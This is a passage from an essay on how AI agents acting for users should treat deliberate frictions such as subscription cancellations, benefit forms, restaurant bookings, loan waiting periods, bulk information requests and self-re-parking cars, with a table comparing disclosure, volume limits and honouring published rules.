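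Desai and Riedl argue that if agents disclose what they are, a business can turn away agents that game its rules, much as some restaurants already refuse online bookings. But a business may write a rule to protect a friction it profits from, and an agent that obeyed every published rule would help it do so.

### Six requests

There are three compromises between full help and refusal. An agent could tell its user about any downside for the user or other people before carrying out the request. It could limit how much it does for any one user. Or it could help with anything lawful unless a site, business or public body has published a rule against it. The table shows how an agent would respond to six requests under each compromise, assuming that the benefit claimant is eligible.

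| Request | Tell the user | Limit the volume | Honour published rules for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a subscription | Useful if there is a fee for leaving | No effect | Could protect sludge |
| Complete a benefit form | Useful for avoiding errors | No effect | Could shut out people who need help |
| Hold ten restaurant tables for one dinner | May persuade some diners | Works | Fails if each restaurant sees one booking |
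| Confirm a loan after a seven-day wait | Works if the agent asks again at the end | No effect | Works if the lender wants the borrower's own answer |
| Send 500 information requests | Useful if fewer would do | Slows one sender, but not 500 senders | Works if the office has a cap |
| Re-park a car every two hours | The driver already knows | No effect | Works if the town has banned it |

Cancelling a subscription is the easiest case, because hardly any customers would endorse the hassle on reflection. The agent should warn its user about any fee for leaving early and then cancel. Strictly obeying published rules would work badly here, because a gym could announce that it accepts cancellations only from humans. The conditions that Pattison and colleagues propose would rule out such a requirement. As long as the gym can impose it, the agent can still write the letter for the member to sign.

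The friction in a benefit form is easier to defend, because it may discourage people who need the money less. But an agent that sees only one person's records can't tell how much other applicants need the money, and the hassle may be keeping out those who need it most. An eligible person who makes one truthful claim is also using the law as intended. The agent should therefore help in full. If the office bans agents, the agent can prepare the answers for its user to copy into the form. That won't help someone who can't use the website, so the office should need a very good reason for a ban. If the office is worried about fraud, an identity check would be less restrictive.

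The diner who wants ten tables plans to choose between ten restaurants on the night. A volume limit would rightly block this, because one party can eat in only one place. But the dishonesty of the bookings is a better reason to refuse than the value of friction. By booking, the diner tells each restaurant that somebody intends to come, which is untrue for at least nine of them. If the restaurants make $40 from each table and can refill half the tables the diner cancels at five o'clock, the nine lose about $180 in total so that one person can decide late. The agent should first ask what the tables are for, though, because someone planning a wedding party may really need ten.

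Reservation bots that resell tables raise the same problem of honesty. Riedl and Desai point out that a restaurant may want to block these bots but still accept an agent acting for a real customer. It can do that only if agents truthfully say whom they work for.

An agent's loyalty to the borrower is itself a reason to keep some of the friction in the seven-day wait for a loan. Under agency law, human agents are expected to interpret their principals' wishes reasonably, and someone who wanted a loan last week may not want it now. The agent can ask again, and answering takes the borrower a few seconds. If the borrower has told the agent not to ask, asking anyway would be paternalistic. But if the lender requires the borrower to reconsider and then confirm, the agent can't honestly say that the borrower has done so.

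The 500 information requests would do far more harm than the other requests if one person made them. At five hours each, they would take 2,500 hours to answer, more than a year's work for one official. The agent should first find out what its user is looking for, because one request for a spreadsheet might replace hundreds of requests for single documents and get the user an answer sooner. If a reporter does need 500 documents, the agent could send the requests at a pace that a person could manage. At an hour per request and 40 hours a week, that would take about three months. If the office still couldn't cope, it could publish a cap on requests.

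A limit on each user doesn't help if 500 people send one request each. The maker of their agents might be the only one to notice the requests in advance, but it would have to monitor what its users ask the government and then decide whether their campaign deserved an answer. It is safer to let the office handle the requests, for example by publishing one reply to all those that ask for the same thing.

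Re-parking is a harder case because none of the compromises does much unless the town prohibits it. The driver already knows what the limit is for, and three moves a day is not many. The argument for preserving the friction is also strongest here, because the purpose of the limit is usually clear, the people harmed by re-parking gain nothing from it, and one carmaker may supply most of the cars that can re-park themselves.

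Even so, the carmaker would struggle to weigh the total effect. Suppose the ten workers on the street with 20 spaces would otherwise each pay $12 a day to use a garage. Re-parking saves them $120, but the garage loses the same amount, and 20 visitors can't park. The total effect depends on what a visit is worth and whether the garage's loss counts, and it may differ from street to street.

Unlike councils, the carmaker knows when it plans to release the feature. It could tell them in advance and leave the feature switched off for six months to give them time to ban re-parking, as Neenah has done. It could then switch the feature on wherever the rules still allowed it.
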